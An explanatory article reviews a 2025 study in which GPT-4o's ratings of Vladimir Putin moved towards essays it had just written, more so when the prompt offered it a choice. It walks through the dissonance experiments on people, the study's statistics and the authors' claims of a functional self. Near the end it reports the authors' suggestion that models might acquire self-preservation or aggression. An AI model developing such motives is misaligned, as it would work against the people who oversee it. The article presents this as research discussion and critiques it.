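# Why GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin differently after writing essays about him

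## The essay-writing method borrowed from psychology

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and offered to the public through ChatGPT. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had the model write an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin and then asked it to rate him. Its ratings moved towards the side it had argued, and they moved further when the researchers told it that it could freely choose which essay to write.

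The design comes from social psychology, where researchers call it induced compliance. An experimenter leads someone to argue for a position, then measures that person's own attitude. Usually the person disagreed with the position beforehand, so the essay is called counter-attitudinal. Lehr and colleagues give the example of someone who opposes single-payer healthcare, drafts an argument for it because somebody asked for help, and then views the policy more favourably. This seems odd, because the writer should be able to tell a real opinion from one written down as a favour.

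### The dull task and the two payments

The classic demonstration did not use essays. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had 71 male students at Stanford University do tedious tasks for an hour. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

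The experimenter then told a false story. He said that the study compared people who arrived with no expectations with people who had just heard from an assistant that the tasks were fun, and that the day's assistant had cancelled. He asked the student to stand in, for pay, and tell the next participant, who was actually an undergraduate the researchers had hired, that the tasks had been enjoyable. He offered some students one dollar and others twenty. He did not ask a control group to stand in.

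Afterwards each student met an interviewer who appeared to be conducting a separate survey for the psychology department. He did not know which group the student was in, and asked how interesting and enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students, most of whom had grown suspicious or refused the job, which left 20 in each group. The control group's average rating was −0.45. Students who were paid twenty dollars gave a similar average of −0.05, while those who were paid one dollar gave +1.35.

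Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted that the smaller payment would change students' opinions more, the opposite of what would happen if money simply worked as a reward. They based this prediction on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that inconsistent thoughts cause discomfort, which pushes people to change one of them. The student knows that the tasks bored him and that he told a stranger they were fun. Since he cannot take back what he said, he can reduce the discomfort by revising his opinion of the tasks.

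The strength of the push depends on what else the student knows. According to Festinger and Carlsmith, if D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what he said, and C is the total weight of those that fit with it, the dissonance depends on D / (D + C). To illustrate with invented weights, suppose the clashing thoughts weigh 4. One dollar is a poor reason for lying, so it might weigh 1, which makes the ratio 4/5, or 0.8. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so it might weigh 12, which lowers the ratio to 4/16, or 0.25. A student paid twenty dollars has a good explanation for his lie and can go on thinking that the tasks were dull.

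Harder arguing by the one-dollar students, who might have persuaded themselves that way, cannot explain the result. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the topic. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure. The evidence is still weaker than the experiment's fame might suggest. Each group had only 20 students, and when the interviewer asked whether they would like to take part in a similar study, the averages fell in the same order but the differences were not statistically significant.

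Daryl Bem's rival account of 1967, self-perception, does without the discomfort: people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would.

### Why choice came to matter

In 1965, Milton Rosenberg found the opposite result, that attitude change grew with the payment (recounted in Helmreich and Collins, 1968, *Studies in Forced Compliance*). A year later, Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich found both patterns in a single study. Small payments changed attitudes more when participants lied to someone's face, while large ones did so when participants wrote an anonymous essay. Their explanation was that an essay may involve no contradiction, because a student who lists good arguments for the other side can regard that as a sign of an open mind.

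Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, thought the cause might instead be that Rosenberg's procedure had left participants little real freedom to refuse. In dissonance theory, knowing they had no choice, like knowing they were paid twenty dollars, is a thought consistent with the act and gives participants a reason for it.

So they varied both the freedom and the payment. The averages below come from Kuru (2011), a set of German seminar slides on the paper. Forty students, about ten to a group, each wrote an essay in favour of a speaker ban for either 50 cents or 2.50 dollars. They then rated their own view from 1 (against the ban) to 7 (for it). Thirteen others gave their view without writing an essay and averaged 1.71.

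| | 50 cents | 2.50 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Free to decline | 2.96 | 1.64 |
| Not free to decline | 1.66 | 2.34 |

When students were offered 50 cents, those who felt free to refuse ended up 1.25 points above the control group, while those without that freedom did not change their views. When the offer was 2.50 dollars, the pattern reversed, and students who felt free to refuse changed less. Choice therefore strengthened the effect of essay-writing only when students had little else to justify writing the essay. The 50-cent condition is the one to compare with GPT-4o, because nobody offered it any money.

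In a second experiment, Linder, Cooper and Jones followed Rosenberg's procedure closely and reproduced his result. When they changed it so that participants heard about the money while they could still refuse, the smaller payment produced the larger change. In *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (1973), an experiment with 108 women and another dull task, the dissonance pattern appeared only when participants had a choice and their lie had unwelcome consequences. Choice became a standard part of the method, but Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, found no significant choice effect across 39 laboratories.

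If experimenters give participants a real choice of which side to argue, most will pick the side they already agree with, and the groups will differ before anyone starts writing. Festinger and Carlsmith raised a related objection to an earlier study by Herbert Kelman. More people in that study complied as the reward rose, so the groups at each reward level were no longer comparable.

Experimenters usually solve this by telling participants the decision is theirs while gently pressing them to comply. Helmreich and Collins had an experimenter explain that he was preparing materials for research on attitude change, describe the recording he needed, and finish with "Can you help us out?" Only six of the 72 students declined. Lehr and colleagues used the same kind of cover story with GPT-4o. In their Choice prompt, which they describe as typical of human dissonance experiments, they told the model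 "You can freely choose which type of essay to write" and added that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the No-Choice prompt, they ordered it to write one of the two types.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A student leaves Festinger's laboratory with a memory of the experiment and perhaps a changed opinion, but a chat model carries nothing comparable out of a conversation. The only text it can draw on when producing its next word is in its context window, which includes the user's messages and its own earlier replies. When GPT-4o reached the questions about Putin, its context window held the request for an essay, the essay, and the instructions for the ratings.

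The model uses that text to calculate a probability for every word that could come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which are often only parts of words.) The software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. An essay of 600 words takes several hundred such draws, and each one affects those that follow.

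Writing the essay does not change the model's parameters. A new conversation does not include the essay, at least if the user has switched off ChatGPT's "memory" feature, as Lehr and colleagues did. Within a conversation, editing an earlier message removes the original message and its answer from the context window. The researchers used that feature to ask each question about Putin without the answers to the others in the context window. "Attitude change" in GPT-4o therefore means a difference between conversations that contain different essays. Nobody has shown a lasting change in the model, and the method could not detect one.

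Because the words come from random draws, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose the probabilities for a rating are 60% for a 3, 25% for a 2.5 and 15% for a 4. A hundred fresh conversations would then give about sixty 3s, with the rest split between 2.5s and 4s. Actual ratings also vary because each conversation contains a differently worded essay. This variation lets researchers treat a model somewhat like a group of people, by running the conversation many times and counting each run as one participant. The comparison is loose, because the runs all sample one system, while human participants are different people with separate histories. In pilot runs, Lehr and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o's answers differed from one day to the next and from one ChatGPT account to another, which random draws from a single fixed set of probabilities would not produce.

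OpenAI introduced GPT-4o as its new flagship model on 13 May 2024 (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). Lehr and colleagues collected nearly all their conversations with it on the ChatGPT website between 14 October and 1 November 2024. Nobody can now repeat the experiments there. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

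The model has lasted longer in the API, the interface through which programmers send requests to OpenAI's models, than in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. The August and November 2024 versions were still available in November 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

### Standardised scores and Cohen's d

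Psychologists rarely report results like these in raw points, because a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on another. Lehr and colleagues convert the points in two ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose three conversations after a control essay end in ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and three after a positive essay end in 4, 5 and 6. The averages are 3 and 5, and the difference between them, two points, is the rating shift.

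A standardised score, or z-score, shows how far a rating is from the average of all the ratings, measured in standard deviations. The six ratings average 4, and their standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average) is about 1.41. Subtracting the average from a rating and dividing by the standard deviation turns a 6 into +1.41 and a 4 into 0. The control group's average becomes −0.71 and the other group's becomes +0.71. A negative z-score therefore means that a rating is below the average of this data set, not that the model gave Putin a bad mark.

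Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation within each invented group is 1, so d is (5 − 3) / 1, or 2. Converting the ratings to z-scores first doesn't change d, because it divides the difference and the standard deviation by the same number. As a rule of thumb, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

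The published statistics for the dull-task experiment imply a d of about 0.8 between the one-dollar group and the control group. The groups' average ratings differed by 1.8 points, and students' ratings typically lay 2.3 points from their group's average. If the ratings had varied half as much within each group, the same 1.8-point difference would have given a d of about 1.6, without any larger change in the students' opinions. Repeated runs of a single model may well vary less than students do, so a larger d for GPT-4o than for people does not by itself mean that its ratings moved further.

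## What GPT-4o was asked and how its ratings moved

Lehr and colleagues ran two studies. The first tested whether writing an essay about Putin changed GPT-4o's ratings of him, and the second tested whether the ratings changed more when the prompt offered a choice.

The preprint of January 2025 had "cognitive consistency" in its title, which Lehr and colleagues changed to "cognitive dissonance" for the version PNAS published on 20 May. "Cognitive consistency" is broader, because psychologists also count Bem's self-perception as a consistency theory, while "dissonance" refers to Festinger's account in particular. Lehr and colleagues kept "cognitive consistency" in the published abstract but, judging by the passage in Orange's *The drive to simulate human behaviour in AI agents*, replaced it with "cognitive dissonance" in the short statement of the paper's significance. They also reworded the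 discussion. The preprint described GPT-4o as "more persuaded by the argument" after choosing to write it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in their critical letter *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, quote the published article as saying that it was "more persuaded by the sheer act" of choosing.

### From the first message to the last rating

Each conversation opened with the cover story about materials for a future study and a request for an essay of about 600 words. In Study 1 the researchers always used the Choice wording. In Study 2 they used it in half of the conversations and told GPT-4o which type of essay to write in the other half. The control essay, about the normal distribution (the bell curve), required a similar amount of writing but no mention of Putin's record.

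GPT-4o had a "choice" in these studies only in the wording of the prompt. The researchers told it to choose freely, but in the same message they named the side they needed. They report that it rarely declined to write the requested essay, and when it did, they discarded the conversation and ran it again.

After GPT-4o finished the essay, the researchers thanked it and announced "an unrelated task". They told it not to base its answers on the earlier task and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin, drawing on its broad knowledge of him and the world. They were worried about demand characteristics, which are cues about the answer the experimenter seems to want. A user who asks for a positive essay about Putin may seem to admire him, and GPT-4o might then rate him highly to please the user. Every conversation included these instructions, so the two main studies cannot show how much difference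 they made.

Four questions followed, each with a scale from 1 to 7 on which 4 was neutral:

- how good or bad a leader Putin is overall
- how positive or negative he is for Russia
- how effective or ineffective his economic policies have been
- how visionary or short-sighted he is

GPT-4o could give whole or fractional ratings. The researchers asked each of the four questions in a separate branch of the conversation, so every answer followed the same essay and instruction, but none followed another rating.

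GPT-4o gave each rating as a number and explained it in words, and the two sometimes disagreed. It might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The researchers had not foreseen this, so their analysis plan had no rule for it. They decided afterwards to record both and average them, and they also reported every result for the words alone and the numbers alone. Two people coded the answers independently. They departed from GPT-4o's number only when it had used the scale's exact labels and those labels contradicted the number.

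To get one score per conversation, the researchers converted each of the four ratings to a z-score, combined the four, and converted the result to a z-score again. The main results are in these units. Because of the conversion, a one-point change counts for more on a question where the ratings vary little.

### Accounts, matched sets and pilots

In Study 1, two researchers used three paid ChatGPT accounts to collect conversations in sets. Each set had one positive, one negative and one control conversation, all on the same account and the same day. In Study 2, three researchers used four paid accounts, and each set had one conversation from each of the six conditions.

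Each complete set included every condition, which kept the differences between accounts and days seen in pilot runs from distorting the comparison. Suppose Putin's ratings from one account were half a point lower than those from the others one day. If the researchers had used that account mainly for negative essays, those essays would have seemed to lower ratings more than they did. With a complete set on that account, every condition drops by the same half point, so the differences between conditions don't change. The sets did not broaden the sample, though. Nearly all of Study 2's 900 conversations come from four accounts over eleven days.

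The researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory feature after finding an unexpected difference between two control groups in their third pilot. GPT-4o had written about the normal distribution in both groups, but its average ratings of Putin's leadership style differed by 0.42 points. It had also saved a note in every control conversation that used the Choice wording and in none that used the No-Choice wording. Because the researchers deleted the notes after each conversation, they suspected that the act of saving a note had changed the answers.

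The researchers also considered using the API, which would have let a script run the conversations. In a pilot using the API, GPT-4o refused to answer at least one question about Putin in each of the 20 No-Choice control conversations. Without control ratings, the researchers could not measure a shift in either direction, so they went back to the website, where refusals were rare.

Lehr and colleagues preregistered the research on 21 October 2024, filing a dated record of their plan. They had finished collecting the Study 1 conversations the day before, but report that they did not examine them until after preregistering. They began collecting data for Study 2 on 22 October. They later found that someone had mistakenly asked for ratings in one Study 2 conversation where GPT-4o had refused to write the essay. They reran that set of six conversations in January 2025, and the pattern of results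 did not change.

The researchers developed the plan through 12 pilots, which makes the preregistration more important. In every pilot, ratings differed after positive and negative essays. The choice effect was less consistent. In the first two pilots, it appeared only for negative essays. The third, with the memory problem, was inconclusive, and a fourth, about the Chinese president Xi Jinping, showed no significant choice effect in 20 conversations per condition. The researchers then tried making GPT-4o agree, after the essay, that it had or had not chosen freely. By their count, this produced a choice effect in four of five pilots. They dropped that step and added the instruction to disregard the essay after a small pilot in which the choice effect looked clearer with the instruction than it had without it.

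Lehr and colleagues fixed the procedure for Study 2 before collecting 900 new conversations, which guards against getting a lucky sample by adjusting prompts until an effect appears. The study cannot show that the choice effect would hold with other reasonable wordings, and the pilots give some reason to doubt that it always would.

*Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), an article about the published paper in Harvard University's news outlet, the Harvard Gazette, says that replications with essays on Xi and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result. The preprint's supplement has two pilots about Xi and one about El-Sisi, with 10 to 20 conversations per condition. The second Xi pilot and the El-Sisi pilot both included the extra question about choosing. Choice had an effect in both directions in the Xi pilot, but only for positive essays in the El-Sisi pilot.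 These pilots suggest that GPT-4o's behaviour isn't limited to essays about Putin, but they are too small and too varied in method to confirm much about choice.

### Study 1: the essays moved the ratings

Study 1 had 50 conversations for each type of essay. The first row of the table shows the combined score, and the other rows show average ratings on the original scale from 1 to 7.

| | After a positive essay | After the control essay | After a negative essay |
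|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score (z) | 1.035 | −0.002 | −1.033 |
| Overall leadership | 4.71 | 3.91 | 3.17 |
| Impact on Russia | 4.57 | 3.03 | 2.44 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.23 | 4.67 | 4.07 |
| Vision | 5.16 | 5.05 | 4.44 |

Average ratings shifted from the control average by 1.037 after positive essays and by 1.031 in the opposite direction after negative ones. Cohen's d is 2.16 for positive essays and 1.80 for negative ones, because ratings varied more between conversations after negative essays. The gap between the average ratings after positive and negative essays is 2.068, with a d of 3.78. For each of these three differences, the probability (P) of one at least as large if the essays had no effect is less than 0.0001.

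The two shifts are less equal when measured in points on the scale. Averaged over the four questions, ratings rose by 0.75 points after a positive essay and fell by 0.64 after a negative one. Ratings on the question about Russia moved by 1.54 points after positive essays, but they also varied the most, so standardising reduced that question's contribution.

The exception is vision, where a positive essay raised GPT-4o's rating of Putin by only 0.11 points over the control essay, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.17). GPT-4o already rated him as slightly visionary after the control essay.

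### Study 2: most of the shift appeared without a choice

Every Study 1 prompt offered a choice, so that study could not show whether the offer made a difference. Study 2 had 150 conversations in each of six conditions. The table gives the average combined score (standard deviation in brackets) and d, which compares each score with that of the control essay in the same choice condition.

| Essay | No-Choice: average | d | Choice: average | d |
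|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 (0.407) | 2.01 | 1.241 (0.397) | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.100 (0.528) | – | 0.005 (0.497) | – |
| Negative | −0.913 (0.654) | 1.37 | −1.081 (0.678) | 1.83 |

The rating shifts follow by subtraction:

- positive essay, No-Choice: 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946
- positive essay, Choice: 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236
- negative essay, No-Choice: −0.913 − (−0.100) = −0.813
- negative essay, Choice: −1.081 − 0.005 = −1.086

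The choice effect is the extra movement in the Choice condition, 0.290 for positive essays and 0.273 for negative ones. About three quarters of the shift in that condition also occurred without an offer of choice, when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay (0.946 / 1.236, or 77%, for positive essays and 0.813 / 1.086, or 75%, for negative ones). By contrast, the students paid 50 cents in Linder, Cooper and Jones's study did not change their views when they had no freedom to refuse. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift under orders is unusual in human research.

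They tested the remaining quarter with a regression model, a formula that predicts each conversation's score from its essay, its choice condition and the combination of the two. The terms for the combination, called interactions, show whether the essay's effect depends on the choice condition. Here they equal the two choice effects from the subtraction. The interaction is 0.290 for positive essays, with a standard error of 0.075 (P < 0.001), and −0.273 for negative essays, with a standard error of 0.097 (P = 0.005). A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study. A range of about two standard errors either side of the estimate puts the size of the choice effect between 0.14 and 0.44 for positive essays, and between 0.08 and 0.46 for negative ones. The study therefore gives good evidence that the wording of the request mattered, but only a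 loose estimate of how much. A check using another model's ratings of the essays did not find that their quality explained the effect.

Comparing the Choice and No-Choice averages directly, without the control group, gives a weaker result for negative essays. The difference is 0.395 (P < 0.0001) for positive essays but only 0.168 (P = 0.03) for negative essays. Using GPT-4o's numbers without its verbal descriptions reduces the difference for negative essays to 0.139, with a P value of 0.069, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

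Lehr and colleagues call this weakness illusory. In the control conversations, the average rating was 0.105 higher with the Choice wording than without it. If that wording raises all ratings of Putin slightly, it adds to the effect of a positive essay and hides part of the effect of a negative one. Correcting for this lowers the effect for positive essays from 0.395 to 0.290 and raises the effect for negative essays from 0.168 to 0.273. The corrected figures are the same as the interactions. With the numbers alone, the interaction for negative essays remains significant (P = 0.010).

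Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on the control groups. The 0.105 difference between them could be due to chance (P = 0.076). In those conversations, GPT-4o chose which type of essay to write about the normal distribution, so it is unclear whether the same small rise would occur in conversations about Putin. The choice effect for positive essays holds with or without the correction. For negative essays, the size of the effect depends on the correction, as does its statistical significance when using the numbers alone.

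### The same results in points

Z-scores make it hard to see how far GPT-4o's ratings moved. The figures below give the rating shifts in Study 2 in points on the scale from 1 to 7, converted using the averages for the separate questions.

| Question | Positive, No-Choice | Positive, Choice | Negative, No-Choice | Negative, Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | +0.51 | +0.72 | −0.48 | −0.74 |
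| Impact on Russia | +0.98 | +1.52 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Economic effectiveness | +0.81 | +0.82 | −0.13 | −0.43 |
| Vision | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Average of the four | +0.59 | +0.79 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

On average, offering GPT-4o a choice added about 0.2 points to the shift after positive essays and about 0.15 points after negative ones. Roughly three quarters of the shift in each direction appeared without the choice.

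The effect of choice varied across the four questions. For positive essays, more than two thirds of the extra movement came from the question about Russia, and the economic and vision ratings hardly changed with choice. For negative essays, the extra movement came from leadership and economic effectiveness, and the Russia question showed none. Overall leadership is the only question with a significant choice effect in both directions, and vision has none in either. If choice generally strengthened whatever attitude the essay expressed, we would expect a more even effect. Some ratings might move more easily than others, but that can't be the whole explanation, because choice affected the Russia rating after positive essays but not after negative ones.

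When GPT-4o was given a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 4.55 on average after writing a positive essay, about midway between "neither good nor bad" and "slightly good". After a negative essay, the average was 3.10, close to "slightly bad". None of its average ratings came close to strong praise or strong condemnation.

The Harvard Gazette gives larger figures, a gap of 1.5 points on leadership and two points on Putin's impact on Russia. These figures agree with the preprint, but they are differences between the average ratings after positive and negative essays, under the Choice wording only. When GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, the same gaps were about 1.0 and 1.5 points.

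### Why the d values do not compare with human ones

The effect size (d) for the difference in ratings after positive and negative essays was 4.18 in the Choice condition and 3.23 in the No-Choice condition. Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous and say that research on people does not find effects this large.

These values are so high mostly because d divides by the spread within each group, which is small here. Ratings from a sample of students would vary more, since some would loathe Putin and perhaps a few would admire him. Running one model repeatedly with the same prompt is more like asking one person the same question 150 times and wiping their memory after each answer.

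The leadership question shows how much the spread of ratings affects d. When GPT-4o was given a choice, writing a positive essay raised its rating by 0.72 of a point, and ratings within the groups typically lay 0.48 of a point from their average. Dividing 0.72 by 0.48 gives a d of 1.50. If people's ratings moved by the same amount but typically lay 1.5 points from their group's average, d would be 0.48, which psychologists would call medium. The 1.5 is a hypothetical figure, but it would be unremarkable for a scale of this kind.

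The problem is extreme in some of the pilots. In one with 15 conversations per essay type, ratings of Putin's impact on Russia under the Choice wording differed by 2.9 points between positive and negative essays, which gave a d of 18.8. The same question in Study 2 had a gap of 2.1 points and a d of 3.5, so the pilot's gap was about 1.4 times as large, but its d was more than five times as large. Lehr and colleagues attribute this partly to the small spread in ratings. In the El-Sisi pilot, all 15 conversations with a freely chosen positive essay ended in a rating of 5, and all 10 matching control conversations ended in a 4. Because the ratings within each group were identical, there was no spread to divide the one-point difference by, and d could not be calculated.

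Combining four questions inflates d further, because random variation in the separate answers partly cancels out. This doesn't happen in an experiment that asks people a single question. For positive essays written with a choice, d was 1.50, 2.31, 1.60 and 0.29 on the individual questions and 2.75 on the combined score.

Distance on the scale is a better basis for comparison, although still a rough one. Festinger and Carlsmith's one-dollar students rated the dull tasks 1.8 points higher than the control group did on a scale spanning ten points, which is 18% of the scale, with a d of about 0.8. GPT-4o's average shift after writing a positive essay in the choice condition was 0.79 of a point on a scale spanning six points, or 13%, with a d of 2.75. GPT-4o therefore moved a smaller share of the scale than the students did, although its d was more than three times theirs. The topics and scales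 differ too much to conclude that people are more changeable than GPT-4o, and the d values don't show the opposite either.

Steven Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that people's evaluations of a public figure don't typically move this much after 600 words. He may be right, since people's views of Putin are probably firmer than their views of a peg-turning task they have just done. Neither study tested this, which would require having people write the same essays and answer the same four questions.

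The timing of the ratings also limits the comparison with people. Festinger and Carlsmith's students gave their ratings to a different person, in what looked like an unrelated survey. GPT-4o got the essay request and the rating questions from the same user in the same conversation, and the instruction to ignore the essay did not remove it from the context window. Lehr and colleagues did not collect ratings in a new conversation, so their figures measure only how an essay affects the ratings that come directly after it.

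## The case for humanlike cognitive dissonance

Steven Lehr expected GPT-4o's ratings of Putin to follow its essays, but for a reason unrelated to dissonance. If the context window already contains praise of Putin, the model's next words are likely to be favourable too. Lehr and colleagues call this context priming a "context window effect". Lehr did not expect that offering the model a choice would matter. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, quotes him as saying the team almost left choice out of its early pilots because the idea seemed too far-fetched. The choice effect became the main evidence for a humanlike explanation.

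### The argument from choice

The argument has five steps:

1. Context priming depends on how the earlier text portrays Putin. It should pull the ratings equally hard whether the prompt offered GPT-4o a choice or ordered it to write.
2. The ratings moved further when the prompt offered a choice, and the quality of the essays does not seem to explain this.
3. People's attitudes also change more after an essay, or change only then, when they believe they chose to write it.
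4. The main theories of why this happens in people all involve a self.
5. GPT-4o therefore has something that does the work of a self.

Lehr and colleagues illustrate the role of the self with the example of someone who likes Macs and has just written an essay in favour of PCs. If her boss ordered the essay, she has nothing to explain, but if she chose to write it, she has to reconcile it with her preference and may decide she likes PCs more than she thought. In Elliot Aronson's version of dissonance theory, the essay clashes with her idea of who she is. In Claude Steele's, it threatens her sense of integrity. In Bem's self-perception theory, she draws a conclusion about herself from what she did. Lehr and colleagues think nobody needs to settle which theory is right, because if it matters whether an agent chose, they argue, the agent must exist, "at least as a point of cognitive reference".

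This would be a good argument against context priming as the whole explanation if the prompts differed only in the choice they offer, but they also differ in tone. It is a weaker argument that GPT-4o has a self, because the theories describe how people become sensitive to choice, and a language model might produce a similar pattern in its answers in another way.

Lehr and colleagues also point to their own surprise. They write that, before knowing the result, they predicted that choice would not affect GPT-4o. They held that expectation before the pilots, but by the time they preregistered the main studies, they "felt relatively certain" of finding the effect. A result is more convincing when researchers didn't expect it, but here the surprise came in the pilots, where the choice effect was uneven.

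### What a "functional analog" of a self means

Lehr and colleagues say that GPT-4o has developed a "functional analog" of the human sense of self, which they define by its effect on behaviour. They describe the human self as a filter on how a person processes information. The analog in GPT-4o would be whatever makes its ratings depend on whether the prompt presented the essay as the model's own choice. Lehr told Dolan that the model behaves "as if it's processing information in relation to itself", and that insulting it will not hurt its feelings.

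The researchers deny that the results show consciousness or free will, or that GPT-4o experiences dissonance as people do. They think the most likely explanation is "a kind of emergent mimicry". They add that behaving like a person doesn't make the model the same as one, and that they don't know how closely its behaviour reflects the mechanisms at work in people.

Lehr and colleagues also write that GPT-4o has developed the beginnings of a humanlike "motivational drive" towards consistency and acquired "facets of human personhood", which is harder to reconcile with this. Mimicry is only a likeness in behaviour, and ratings that differ from one prompt to another are evidence of that likeness. A drive would have to cause the behaviour.

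Mahzarin Banaji, another co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the shift was larger when GPT-4o "believed" it had chosen freely. The researchers did not check for that belief in either main study. Experimenters usually ask human participants how free they felt, but GPT-4o was not asked.

Some of the pilots asked GPT-4o whether it had had a choice about the essay. In one that Lehr and colleagues ran through the API, it frequently answered that it had not, even though the prompt had told it to choose freely. (They concede that it was partly right, since the choice was an illusion.) Even so, the gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was larger with the free-choice wording (2.2 standardised units) than when the prompt ordered the essay (1.3). The pilot had only about 20 conversations per condition and no usable control ratings, and the researchers did not separately analyse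 the conversations in which GPT-4o denied having a choice. Still, it gives no support to the idea that the model has to "believe" it chose.

### Language as the carrier, and the safety concern

Lehr and colleagues also argue that because GPT-4o learned from human language, any humanlike tendency it shows must be at least partly present in language. Earlier research had found social biases in text, but there was no obvious reason to expect dissonance there. They compare this with studies of animals that lack language, including capuchin monkeys, and rats that valued a reward more after working harder for it. They conclude that language is not necessary for consistency effects but is enough to pass them on to an AI model.

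Results from a single chat model cannot establish that language is enough to produce humanlike cognitive dissonance. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on images and audio as well as text, then tuned it to behave as a helpful assistant. The tuning may have made it sensitive to the difference between a polite request and an order. Running the same prompts on a model trained only on text, before any tuning, would be a better test.

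Some writers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, have argued against expecting AI systems to develop humanlike drives, because these systems never faced the evolutionary pressures that produced ours. Lehr and colleagues reply that a model might pick up a drive from human writing without having to evolve it. They say that experts on existential danger from AI usually discuss weapons and carelessly chosen goals, as in the thought experiment about an AI that starves humanity to make paperclips. They think the fear of an AI with its own motives that conflict with human interests has belonged more to science fiction, but that their results make it less far-fetched. They ask what else a model might acquire if GPT-4o could acquire a tendency towards consistency without anyone intending it, and mention self-preservation and aggression.

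The general worry is reasonable, because training on human writing can give a model habits its developers did not plan, whether or not dissonance is one of them. But the Putin experiments add little evidence of dangerous motives. GPT-4o's average answers moved by less than a point on a seven-point scale, within a single conversation, and neither study gave it a chance to pursue a goal of its own.

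### Did GPT-4o already disapprove of Putin?

Dissonance theory explains why people change their minds after writing an essay that conflicts with their views. Writing an attack on Putin creates no such conflict for someone who already disapproves of him. Yet in Study 1, negative essays moved GPT-4o's ratings almost as far as positive ones. If GPT-4o already disapproved of Putin, dissonance cannot explain the shift after negative essays.

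The ratings after control essays are the best guide to GPT-4o's initial view of Putin, and they do not show general disapproval. In Study 1, its average rating for his overall leadership was just below the neutral point of 4. It leaned against him on his impact on Russia and in his favour on economic effectiveness and vision. The control averages in the pilots were similar for leadership (just under 4), impact on Russia (about 3) and economic effectiveness (nearly 5), but higher for vision (over 5.8). The pilots' only other question about Putin was on his leadership style. Its control averages were all unfavourable but ranged from 2.52 to 3.70, so even this "attitude" was not very stable.

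GPT-4o therefore had no clear view of Putin's overall leadership for either essay to contradict. A rating near 4 might be a balanced judgement or a way to avoid giving one. Avoidance is plausible because leadership was one of the two questions that GPT-4o always refused to answer in the API pilot's No-Choice control conversations.

The Russia question is a clearer test because GPT-4o started with an unfavourable view. Writing a negative essay matched that view, but it still lowered the rating by 0.59 points in Study 1 and 0.56 in Study 2, with or without a choice. Dissonance doesn't explain this drop, but ordinary persuasion might, because people can become firmer in a view by writing in its favour. Vaidis and colleagues had their control group write a neutral essay, instead of one the students agreed with, because of that possibility.

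The choice effect seems to support dissonance more strongly when broken down by question. The table shows the control ratings from Study 1 and the extra change in ratings that choice produced in Study 2, both in points on the seven-point scale.

| Question | Control rating | Added by choice, positive essay | Added by choice, negative essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on Russia | 3.03 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
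| Overall leadership | 3.91 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Economic effectiveness | 4.67 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Vision | 5.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For positive essays, choice made the most difference on the Russia question, where the essay contradicted GPT-4o's starting view, and almost none on the economy and vision, where the essay matched that view. For negative essays, choice made no difference on Russia but added 0.30 points on the economy. Dissonance theory predicts roughly this pattern, which would explain why the choice effect was so uneven. The pilots on vision and economic policy also fit, since in both, choice clearly strengthened the effect of only the negative essays.

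Other results do not fit. GPT-4o rated Putin as visionary, yet in Study 2 choice added only 0.05 points to the effect of a negative essay on that question. In one pilot it already rated the Chinese president Xi Jinping as slightly good, and choice strengthened positive essays about him as much as negative ones. Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation. After positive essays, average ratings of Putin in Study 1 never rose much above 5, so choice had little room to add more where the control rating was already close to 5. This explanation works less well for negative essays on the Russia question. The average rating after those essays was 2.44 in Study 1 but about 2 in a pilot, so the Study 1 rating still had room to fall.

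Nobody planned this comparison in advance and it rests on a few averages, but it suggests a useful experiment. Researchers could pick one leader whom GPT-4o clearly rates badly and another whom it clearly rates well, then test whether choice matters only when the essay goes against the rating.

### Most of the shift needed no choice

The No-Choice shift was about three quarters as large as the shift with a choice. Lehr and colleagues concede that this is "atypical" of people and may come from a second process, such as context priming.

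The concession limits their claim a good deal, because by their own reasoning only the choice effect is evidence of dissonance rather than context priming. They are less careful in the abstract, where they describe the overall shift towards the essays' positions as mimicking human consistency effects.

### The human choice effect is itself in doubt

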